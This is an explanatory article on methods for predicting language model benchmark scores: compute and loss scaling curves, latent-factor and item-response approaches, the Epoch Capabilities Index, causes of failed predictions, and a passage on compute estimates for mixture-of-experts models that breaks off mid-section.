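# Predicting benchmark scores when training methods change: mixture-of-experts, RLHF, synthetic data and reasoning training

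## How benchmark scores are predicted from earlier models

Benchmark score prediction means estimating how well an AI model will do on a test before anyone has run that test on it, and sometimes before the model exists. A forecaster collects the scores of earlier models, looks for a relation between those scores and something already known about each model, and uses that relation to estimate the new model's score. Developers use these predictions to decide how large a training run to pay for, and evaluators use them to save money. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that a new release now comes with scores on more than 40 tests, and that a user's own round of testing can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

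A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers share to compare models, a definition close to the one in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and SWE-bench Verified has programming tasks. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right.

The models are language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It can include training on example instructions and answers, training towards the answers people prefer, and training on problems whose answers a program can check. Nearly all the models the public uses have been post-trained.

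Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. For a standard transformer, the network design behind practically all current language models, a common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 7B, with about 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs by this estimate. Most predictions use only pretraining compute, so a base model and every chat model later built on it have the same value of C.

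### Logits and latent factors

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate. A five-point gain removes a tenth of a model's errors if the model starts at 50%, but five-sixths of them if it starts at 94%. Forecasters therefore usually convert a score p into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% have logits of about 0, 1 and 2. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), converts a logit back into a score.

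The use of this is easiest to see with invented numbers. Here are four imaginary models on three imaginary tests, with logits in brackets.

| | Easy test | Middling test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% (1) | 12% (−2) | 0.2% (−6) |
| Model B | 88% (2) | 27% (−1) | 2% (−4) |
| Model C | 95% (3) | 50% (0) | 12% (−2) |
| Model D | 98% (4) | 73% (1) | not yet run |

The pattern is clearer in logits, where each model scores one unit higher than its predecessor on the first two tests and two units higher on the hard test. Model D should therefore have a logit of 0 on the hard test, which is a score of 50%. Someone who looked only at the percentages in the last column would see a recent gain of ten points and might guess 22%.

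The whole table follows from one number per model, its place on the ladder from A to D, and two numbers per test. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank: a few underlying quantities generate all its entries. An underlying quantity of this kind is a latent factor, a number that nobody observes directly and that a statistician estimates from many scores at once. With two factors, the general form is

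logit(score of model m on benchmark b) ≈ μ_b + u_m1·v_b1 + u_m2·v_b2,

where μ_b is the benchmark's average level, the u's are the model's factors and the v's record how strongly the benchmark depends on each.

### From training compute to score

The oldest kind of predictor takes training compute as its input. Its background is the discovery of neural scaling laws around 2020: as developers add compute, a model's error at predicting text falls along a smooth power law. Benchmark scores do not follow a power law. They sit at the level of guessing for a while, climb, and flatten near the top, and a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute fits this shape reasonably well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, write it as

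score = y₀ + L·σ(a + β·log₁₀ C).

Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, β sets how steeply the curve rises, and a shifts it left or right. They do not allow β to be negative. They fit the curve to the upper edge of the observed scores instead of the average, and call the result a capability boundary. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary is a score of 0.54 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

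Besides a calendar date, training compute (C) is the only input that lets a planner predict scores before training begins. But C does not measure how well the developer used that compute. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) consider one global curve inadequate because model families differ in architecture, data and training procedure. They give each family its own unobserved starting level, then predict scores from that level, model size and training tokens.

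### From pretraining loss to score

A developer in the middle of a training run has a better input than compute, namely the model's loss. Loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Prediction then takes two steps. The first extrapolates the loss from small training runs to a large one, in the form that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as

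loss ≈ α·C^(−β) + γ,

with γ as the loss that no amount of compute removes. The second converts loss into a score through another sigmoid. Meta used this procedure for Llama 3, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows it, with a separate curve for each benchmark.

The accuracy of the prediction depends heavily on which loss is used. The loss can be averaged over all the tokens of some validation text or, as Meta did, over only the tokens of the benchmark's correct answers. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares both with a learned weighting, for which a small language model scores the tokens. On MMLU, the mean squared errors were 0.024 for all tokens, 0.033 for answer tokens and 0.0015 for the learned weighting. With scores between 0 and 1, those are typical misses of about 15, 18 and 4 points. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, however,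 the plain average over all tokens did best.

This approach assumes that average loss determines every benchmark score and that the relation is logistic (sigmoid), as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. Both assumptions are doubtful. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on later tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found a close fit to a linear law, the form earlier work had reported for suitably transformed scores, in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. The first step, predicting loss from compute, is reliable, and most of the problems arise in the second, predicting benchmark scores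 from loss.

### From some benchmarks to others

Another approach predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, without using information about the training run. This works because benchmark scores correlate far more strongly than the benchmarks' subjects would suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. A model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks covering models released over many years correlate highly without being much help in separating two models released around the same time.

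The number of latent factors in the scores depends on which table is analysed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest factor, general capability, explains about half of the variance. A weaker second factor, on the border of statistical significance, separates Anthropic's Claude models from most others. Claude models are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with software tools, but less good at vision and mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed 84 models and 133 benchmarks, found that two factors predicted withheld scores best, and used that result to build a predictor called BenchPress. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) adapts their method to 54 measures from agentic benchmarks and reaches a median error of 6.3 points, though with only 16 combinations of model and testing software.

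#### Observational scaling laws, step by step

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined the factor approach with the compute approach. A scaling law in compute holds within one model family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, because models in a family share a training recipe. But a family typically has three to five members, too few to fit a reliable curve, and models from different families do not fall on the same curve. They hypothesized that all families share the same few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

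They first collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Some of the families had been trained mainly on code or synthetic text. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation, to reduce the eight scores to three numbers per model, which they call S_m. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all eight scores, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

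Next came a check on compute. Within each family f for which they could find or estimate the training compute, the components should rise in a straight line with its logarithm:

S_m ≈ θ_f·log C_m + ν_f.

For the first component they did, with an R² above 0.9 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect line). The subscript f carries the hypothesis: θ_f and ν_f differ from family to family, and nothing else in the scheme does. The last step links the three numbers to the test that one wants to predict. With E_m as the model's error rate there,

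E_m ≈ h·σ(β·S_m + α),

where h is a scale factor between 0.8 and 1 that in most of their fits came out as 1. This curve pools models from every family, so it rests on dozens of points instead of three to five. To keep the result readable, they also translate each model's capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weak models and predicting the scores of strong ones. By default, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 larger models. The curves predicted where models would start to succeed at tasks that other researchers had said models learn suddenly with scale, and were much more accurate than curves based on compute alone. For two agentic benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and held out the top tenth, including GPT-4.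 Curves fitted to the weaker models predicted GPT-4's scores accurately. A scaling law based on compute could not have made this prediction, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute.

Placing a new model on the curve, however, requires its scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. For a model that hasn't been built yet, the forecaster has to use θ_f and ν_f instead and assume that the model belongs to a known family.

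Cai and colleagues object that fitting separate scaling coefficients for each pair of model family and benchmark produces a model that is hard to interpret, fits poorly and predicts weakly. Kearns (2026), in his Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant principal component is largely a proxy for model size. Principal components also include measurement noise from the benchmarks used to compute them. His alternative uses model size to help estimate capabilities and allows for error in each score, and it predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately.

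### From a few questions to a whole benchmark

The same idea works inside a single benchmark. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each question j a difficulty d_j and a slope a_j, and each model an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a_j·(θ − d_j)).

A forecaster fits the question parameters to the right and wrong answers of many older models, then picks a small, informative subset of questions. The new model answers only these, and θ is estimated from its answers. The predicted score is the average of the formula over all the questions, including those the new model never saw. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list several earlier methods of this kind. metabench and tinyBenchmarks both choose questions by item response theory, and metabench keeps 3% of the questions of six benchmarks. Anchor Points chooses by the correlations between questions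 across models, and DISCO by how much models disagree. Nearly all of these methods need a record of which models got which questions right, which public reports seldom contain. *Item Response Scaling Laws* also uses the question-level model to extrapolate in compute, which avoids the delicate second fit from loss to score.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch AI applies the item-response formula one level up, with whole benchmarks in the place of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind the index:

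score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, not compute, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

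Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before the fit, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0 and, where the share of faulty questions is known, the best attainable score counts as 1. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower tiers, so a raw score of 57% there becomes 1. Many models have scores at several settings, for instance with more or less thinking before the answer. Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark among results that share a model name and release date. The index therefore reflects each model's best results, which probably come from its most expensive settings.

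Models with too little data are excluded. The simpler statement of the rule requires four benchmark scores, but *Methodology* requires four between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. The stricter version makes sense given the shape of the curve, because a score of 99% is compatible with almost any capability well above the benchmark's difficulty, and four such scores would narrow the capability estimate very little. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

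Epoch then estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The original paper did this by least squares on 1,324 scores. The current index uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. Neither version uses compute, release date or developer. The units are arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. New results can slightly shift the values of old models because everything is estimated together.

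To predict a missing score, one puts the model's capability into the benchmark's curve. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores for benchmarks with more than 40 results. Those scores were already used in the fit, so this is a much easier test than predicting a new model's scores. The residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, are far from random. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, as one would expect if Anthropic trains harder for code. A single number per model cannot represent such differences between skills, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification.

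The simplest way to predict benchmark scores is to plot the best score so far against release date, fit a line and extend it. This doesn't work for long on individual benchmarks, which saturate quickly, but it works for longer on an index that combines them. On the original paper's scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best score rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extend the line to about 4.4 in October 2028, and call the forecast naive because it doesn't model what drives the trend.

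### The assumption they share

All these methods assume that the new model resembles the models in the data in certain ways. Compute curves assume that the new developer gets about as much performance from each FLOP as earlier developers did. Loss curves assume that models with equal loss have equal skill. Factor methods and the Epoch index assume that benchmark scores will keep rising together in the same proportions, and question-level methods assume that hard questions will stay hard relative to easy ones. Trend lines based on release dates assume that progress will continue at the same pace. A change in architecture, data or training can break one of these assumptions without breaking another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the score attainable at a given level of compute, and that their curves would then need updating.

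Whether the resemblance will last depends on why benchmark scores move together, and Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possibilities. There may be one underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves every score. Or there may be many separate abilities that developers happen to pay for at the same time because customers want all of them. Past scores look nearly the same in both cases. The essay treats the Claude factor as slight evidence for the second, in which the correlations would last only as long as developers keep spending on all the abilities together.

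## Four ways a prediction fails on a new kind of model

A prediction can fail on a new model for four reasons: the model lies outside the range of the earlier ones, the relation between the scores has changed, a new latent factor has appeared, or the evaluators have measured a score differently. A single wrong prediction is not enough to tell which reason applies. Each needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can make the next prediction worse. For example, if a stricter limit on answer length caused the error, refitting the line to the new score will worsen predictions for models tested without that limit.

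### An example with two benchmarks

Suppose that all earlier models obey one rule on two imaginary benchmarks, X and Y:

logit(Y) = logit(X) − 1.

A model with 50% on X scores 27% on Y, and a model with 73.1% on X scores 50% on Y. A model trained in a new way then scores 88.1% on X, which is a logit of 2, so the rule predicts a logit of 1 on Y, or 73.1%. It actually scores 50%, a logit of 0, so the residual is −23.1 points, or −1 in logits.

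The miss is unlikely to be due to chance. If Y has 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the miss is more than six times as large. In real data, the earlier models would also scatter around the line, so a forecaster would have to compare the miss with that scatter before looking for a cause.

### The model lies outside the old range

In this case the same relation, logit(Y) = g(logit(X)), holds for old and new models, but the forecaster has data on only part of its range. A straight line fits g well over the range of the earlier models but badly beyond it.

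Suppose that no earlier model scored above 50% on X, and that half of Y's questions are far harder than the other half. Weak models improve on Y by answering more of the easier questions, and their scores stay close to the line as they do. A model with 88.1% on X answers nearly all the easier questions but very few of the hard ones, so it scores about 50% on Y. Any model that reached 88.1% on X would have fallen short of the prediction in the same way, however it was trained.

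The most useful measurement is therefore the Y score of a model trained the old way that also reaches about 88% on X. If it also scores 50% on Y, the curve bends. Such a model may not exist, because developers have little reason to scale up a method they have abandoned. The next best measurement is the Y score of a smaller model trained the new way, with an X score inside the old range. If the old rule predicts that Y score correctly, the new method probably didn't cause the error.

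The range is harder to judge when a predictor has several inputs. A model's mathematics and general-knowledge scores may each be ordinary, but the model can still be unlike anything in the data if no earlier model combined such strong mathematics with such weak general knowledge.

### The relation has moved

Another possibility is that g differs for the new kind of model. Suppose every model trained in the new way, including those well inside the old range, obeys logit(Y) = logit(X) − 2. This could happen if developers added training material that resembles X, and each new model gained one logit on X and nothing on Y. Without that material, the model in the example would have scored 73.1% on X, and the old rule would have correctly predicted 50% on Y.

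Testing more models of the new kind, especially weak ones, can show whether the old rule or the new one fits better. For a model that scores 50% on X, the old rule predicts 27% on Y and the new one predicts 12%. If several new models of different sizes all score about one logit below the old rule's predictions, the forecaster can keep the slope and lower the constant.

A third benchmark helps identify which of the two scores is out of line. Suppose it has a well-established relation with Y. If that relation predicts 50% on Y for the new model, the score on X is unusually high for a model of this ability. If it predicts 73%, the score on Y is unusually low.

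### A new latent factor has appeared

The earlier models may have differed in only one respect that mattered for X and Y, while the new models differ in two:

logit(Y) = logit(X) − 1 + v·u.

Here u is a model's level on the additional factor, relative to what is usual for models of its general strength, and v is how much Y depends on that factor. All the earlier models had u = 0, but the new model has v·u = −1. The factor could be skill with long documents, if Y has long documents and X has only short questions. Earlier models would have improved at short questions and long documents together, while the new model would have improved only at short questions.

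The forecaster can't estimate v, the effect of u, from the old scores because u never varied among the old models. Adding a second factor to the old fit doesn't help. The forecaster needs scores from several new models that differ in u.

A new factor produces misses that vary from model to model, unlike a moved relation. One new model with 88.1% on X scores 50% on Y, while another that is unusually good with long documents might have v·u = +0.5 and score 82%, above the prediction. Predictions for each model should also miss on other benchmarks with long documents, by an amount that depends on each benchmark's v, and hold elsewhere. But with only one new model and two benchmarks, no calculation can distinguish a new factor from a moved relation, since both subtract one logit.

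*One Capability or Many?* (2026) sets out a practical test for additional factors, using 96 models and twelve economic benchmarks. It hides one benchmark at a time and predicts it from the other eleven with increasingly rich inputs: release timing and scale, then the model's mean score, the first factor alone, three factors, and finally three factors plus other facts about the model. If three factors predict the hidden benchmark better than one does, the additional two carry useful information. The test can find only factors in which the 96 models already differ, so it would miss one that first appears in the next model.

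### The measurement has changed

The new model may also be just as good as predicted, with a published score that doesn't reflect it. One can write the observed score as

logit(Y observed) = logit(Y) + δ,

where δ depends on the test conditions: the harness (the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes the test), the effort that the model may spend on each answer, and the version of the test. In the example, the new model might score 73.1% under the old conditions and 50% under a limit on answer length that cuts off just under a third of its correct answers.

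A change in how X is tested causes the same error. Suppose the evaluators let the new model use tools on X, and it would have scored 73.1% without them. Then a score of 50% on Y is what the old rule predicts from the score without tools. This is easy to overlook because the error appears on Y, which was tested normally.

Evaluators can fix this by rerunning the new model on both tests under the old conditions. If the old harness no longer works, they can run some old models under the new conditions and estimate δ from the difference. This is less reliable because δ can differ between models. For example, a length limit does not lower the score of a model that writes short answers.

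### Further measurements that separate the causes

The table gives the Y score that each explanation implies for three further measurements, all made under the old test conditions. Every row except the first is for the case where the earlier models cover the whole range of X.

| Cause of the miss | Old-style model with 88.1% on X | New-style model with 50% on X | The original new model, tested again |
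|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the old range | about 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Relation has moved | 73% | 12% | 50% |
| New latent factor | 73% | varies with the model | 50% |
| Measurement has changed | 73% | 27% | 73% (or 50%, with a lower score on X) |

Testing the original model again is usually the cheapest step and the natural first one. One new-style model with 50% on X is not enough to distinguish a moved relation from a new factor, because a model with v·u = −1 would also score 12%. Causes can also combine. If a change in the harness accounts for half a logit and a bend in the curve for the rest, a second test under the old conditions would bring the score to 62% instead of 73%.

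Statisticians face a similar problem when they apply the results of a medical trial to a different population. They usually assume overlap, meaning that the trial included people like those in the new population, and exchangeability, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics would on average have the same outcome in either population. A model outside the old range violates overlap. A moved relation or a new factor violates exchangeability, but when the cause is a new factor, a forecaster can restore exchangeability by measuring u and adding it to the inputs. Changed test conditions are a separate problem because the two groups of scores no longer measure the same thing.

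### An experiment with weak and strong models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied methods that predict a model's benchmark score from its answers to a few questions. They measured how much accuracy these methods lose when the new models (target models) are stronger than all the older models (source models), whose answers to every question are on record.

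They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks came from the HELM-Lite leaderboard, five from GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tests), seven from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and the last was ImageNet, a test for image classifiers. The main text reports at least 84 models per benchmark, but the appendix lists 83 for HELM-Lite, 87 for GLUE, 110 for ImageNet and 448 for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each target model answered 50 questions, and the error was the absolute difference between its estimated and true scores, averaged over all target models.

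They divided the models in two ways. In the first, a random 75% of the models were sources and the other 25% were targets, so the two groups were alike. In the second, the weakest 50% on the benchmark were sources and the strongest 30% were targets. They repeated every experiment 100 times and ran further versions with 100 and 200 questions. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| Method | How it estimates the full score | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
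|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sampling with regression | ridge regression on the same kind of sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random search with regression | the best of 10,000 such samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | regression that keeps only a few questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Double-Optimize | chooses questions and weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
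| Principal components | fills in the missing answers from a few factors | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | weighted average of typical questions | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, predictor | regression on typical questions | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| P-IRT | item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | P-IRT mixed with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | random-sample average, corrected with predictions from source models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

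With similar models, ridge regression on a random sample of 50 questions beat nearly every more elaborate method. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It was fitted on the source models to predict the full score from the answers to those questions, and it reduced the error from 4.8 points to 2.9. Choosing the questions more carefully, by searching through 10,000 samples for the best one, reduced the error by only another 0.2 points.

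When the target models were stronger, the ranking reversed. The regression's error rose to 13.6 points, while the plain average's stayed almost the same at 4.6. Only AIPW still beat the plain average overall, by 0.6 points with 50 questions and by almost nothing with 200.

The figures in the table come from the preprint that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt posted on 9 June 2025. The abstract of *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, covers the same 11 methods and 19 benchmarks and reaches the same conclusion, but gives no error figures.

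#### Why the plain average held up

A random-sample average uses no information about other models, so they don't need to resemble the new one. In the theoretical analysis in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), all the randomness comes from which questions are drawn. For a model with true score p and a sample of n questions from a large benchmark, the typical absolute error is about 0.8·√(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 questions, that is 5.6 points for a model at 50% and 4.5 points for a model at 80%, close to the measured averages. The error depends on the model's score but not on how the developer trained it.

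People want a better method than random sampling because, by the same formula, halving the error takes four times as many questions, and a single unlucky draw can be far off. *Random Is Almost Enough?* describes random sampling as often strong but unstable for this reason.

Regression saves questions when the models are similar. In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results, regression on 50 questions missed by 2.9 points on average, while random sampling with 100 questions missed by 3.3. These averages don't support their further claim that random sampling with twice as many questions outperforms every other method, even when the models are similar.

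#### Why the regression failed

This is probably partly because regression pulls every estimate towards the average of the source models. Suppose the source models' true scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sample of 50 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best linear estimate then places a model only 10²/(10² + 7²), or about two-thirds, as far from the average as its observed score. This is sensible for a model similar to the source models, because a high result on the sample is partly luck. But for a new model with a true score of 80%, the estimate is near 67%, which is 13 points too low.

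This cannot fully explain the regression's error on strong models. In the same invented case, using 200 questions would halve the noise and reduce the miss to about 4 points, but the measured error fell only from 13.6 points to 11.1. The shortage of source models probably contributes too. Half of the HELM-Lite models is about 41, and a regression with 200 questions and 41 models has to rely heavily on its penalty, which shrinks the estimates further.

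The two methods based on item response theory did much better, at 5.1 and 4.7 points. Their ability parameter can rise above that of any source model, and the predicted score rises with it. They no longer beat the plain average, but they did not fail badly. This suggests that much of the regression's error came from how it extrapolates rather than from a large change in how strong models answer questions. It is also consistent with the work of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who successfully used sigmoid curves to predict the performance of strong models from weak ones.

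On ImageNet, regression more than halved the error of random sampling when the source models covered all levels of accuracy. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used only source models below 80% accuracy, regression still beat random sampling for targets below 80%, but became much worse for targets above it.

#### Better methods and their limits

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, later reused the HELM-Lite and Open LLM Leaderboard records from the experiment. They chose questions that carry a lot of information about the full score and little about each other. They then used a form of ridge regression that can give weight to pairs of questions, since answering both correctly may be more informative than the two answers separately. With 30 source models and 5% of the questions, this combination predicted scores more accurately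 than the earlier methods.

Even where the methods work, an average error of about three points is large compared with the differences people want to measure. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark before a small sample ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no method ranked models 3.5 points apart that reliably on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Reliable rankings of fairly close models often took 250 questions, and at that size random sampling was about as good as the specialised methods. Yauney and colleagues divided the models at random, so these limits apply even without a change in the kind of model.

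### Similarity between models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also examined whether predictions are worse for models whose answers differ more from the source models' answers. They used a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement, because two models with 95% accuracy agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated.

For a target model with score p and a source model with score p′, the agreement expected by chance is

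c_exp = p·p′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′),

the probability that two independent models are both right or both wrong. The observed agreement c_obs is the share of questions on which they really are both right or both wrong. The similarity is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

averaged over all the source models. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two models that both score 70% would agree on 58% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5.

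With any method, fifty questions give a more precise estimate for a model that scores 95% than for one that scores 50%. If the models near 95% also happened to be the most similar to the source models, similarity would appear to reduce the error even if it had no effect. To correct for this, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt divided each model's error by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of its answers, where p is the model's score.

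After this correction, less similar models had larger errors under almost every method. The correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks for random sampling with regression, and it was also negative for AIPW. For plain random sampling it was close to zero, as expected. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 questions had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but a higher error for the least similar models. The pattern is consistent, but a correlation of −0.2 is weak and would account for only 4% of the variation in errors. Low similarity is therefore a warning sign, but it can't be used to estimate how far off a given prediction will be.

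Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that existing methods assume new models answer consistently with the source models, and that this often isn't so. Their method selects questions separately for each new model. In tests on five benchmarks and more than 300 models, its average error was 31.4% lower than that of the best existing methods. *ProEval* (2026), which uses source models to decide what to test next, grouped models by their results on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and found three outside the main cluster. These three behaved so differently from the source data that it was difficult to learn anything useful about them in advance.

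One weakness of the similarity measure is that it counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) objects to a closely related measure for this reason. The problem matters less for predicting scores, since all wrong answers are scored the same, but a new model can make quite different mistakes from its predecessors and still appear similar.

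The measure's other weakness is that it still depends on the gap in accuracy between the two models, even after the correction for chance. If the source model scores 50% and the target scores 80%, answering every question the source model can answer plus others, they disagree on 30% of questions and their similarity is only 0.4. For scores of 30% and 90%, the highest possible similarity is about 0.09. A much stronger model therefore counts as dissimilar even if the same questions are easy and hard for both models.

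### Strength and training method

The experiment separates models by their accuracy on the benchmark, not by how their developers trained them. The strongest 30% will include larger models, newer models and models with different post-training, in unknown proportions. The ImageNet models are image classifiers, so RLHF and chains of reasoning are not relevant to them. The experiment therefore can't show whether mixture-of-experts designs, synthetic data or reasoning training caused any of the rise from 2.9 to 13.6 points.

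The design guarantees one of the four causes, a model outside the old range. Changed measurement probably plays a small part, because most of the scores come from leaderboards that test their models the same way. Moved relations and new factors may well contribute, but the design cannot separate their effects from the effect of model strength.

The split also makes prediction harder than it is in most real forecasts. It leaves out the 20% of models between the two groups, which creates a gap between the best source model and the weakest target. A forecaster predicting the next model normally has data on the current best one, so the error in an ordinary forecast could be well below 13.6 points.

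Random splits have the opposite fault. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was below 15% of the actual score for 35 of 49 benchmarks. A random split is a fair test for filling gaps in a table of existing models, but it usually leaves close relatives of each model in the data, which the first model of a new kind doesn't have.

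To isolate the effect of a training method, a researcher would fit the predictor to models trained the old way, then compare its errors on two other groups with the same range of accuracy, one trained the old way and one the new way. Larger errors on the second group could not be explained by its models being stronger. Some earlier work, as Yauney and colleagues note, splits models by family or release date, which is closer to what a forecaster faces. But newer models are usually stronger as well, so even a split by date has to match models on accuracy before it can show how the training method affects the errors.

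## Mixture-of-experts models and predictions from size or compute

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the smaller number it uses for each token. A dense model, the older design, uses every parameter for every token, so a single number N describes both how much it can store and how much computation it does per token. Predictors built on dense models use N without having to choose between sizes. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa et al., 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among leading MoE models, so forecasters now often have to choose which size to use.

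### Inside an MoE layer

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them.

A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert:

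s = xᵀ·W_router.

It keeps the k highest scores, drops the others, and turns the kept ones into weights that add up to 1:

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), with the sum over the k chosen experts.

Only the chosen experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their results:

y = Σ g_i·FFN_i(x).

With four experts, k = 2 and scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, the router picks the first and third experts and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do nothing for this token, though they may process the next one. Developers usually penalize uneven use of the experts during training, because the router can otherwise send almost all tokens to a few of them.

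A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters include all its experts, while its active parameters are those used to process a single token. Sparsity is the share of experts not used for a token, or 1 − k/E when k of E experts are active. Mistral's Small 4 model activates 4 of its 128 experts per token, so its sparsity is 97%. It has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. That is 5% of the parameters, compared with 3% of the experts, because the attention parameters are used for every token.

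### What happens to the compute estimate

The formula C ≈ 6ND counts about six operations for every parameter per training token. An idle expert uses no operations, so for an MoE model N has to be the number of active parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) use this version in *Parameters vs FLOPs* and consider it a good estimate.

Mistral (2026) lists its Large 4 model with 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. Suppose that it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which is an assumption made only for this example. The two counts then give

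6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs from active parameters,

6 × (1.05 × 10¹²) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs from total parameters.

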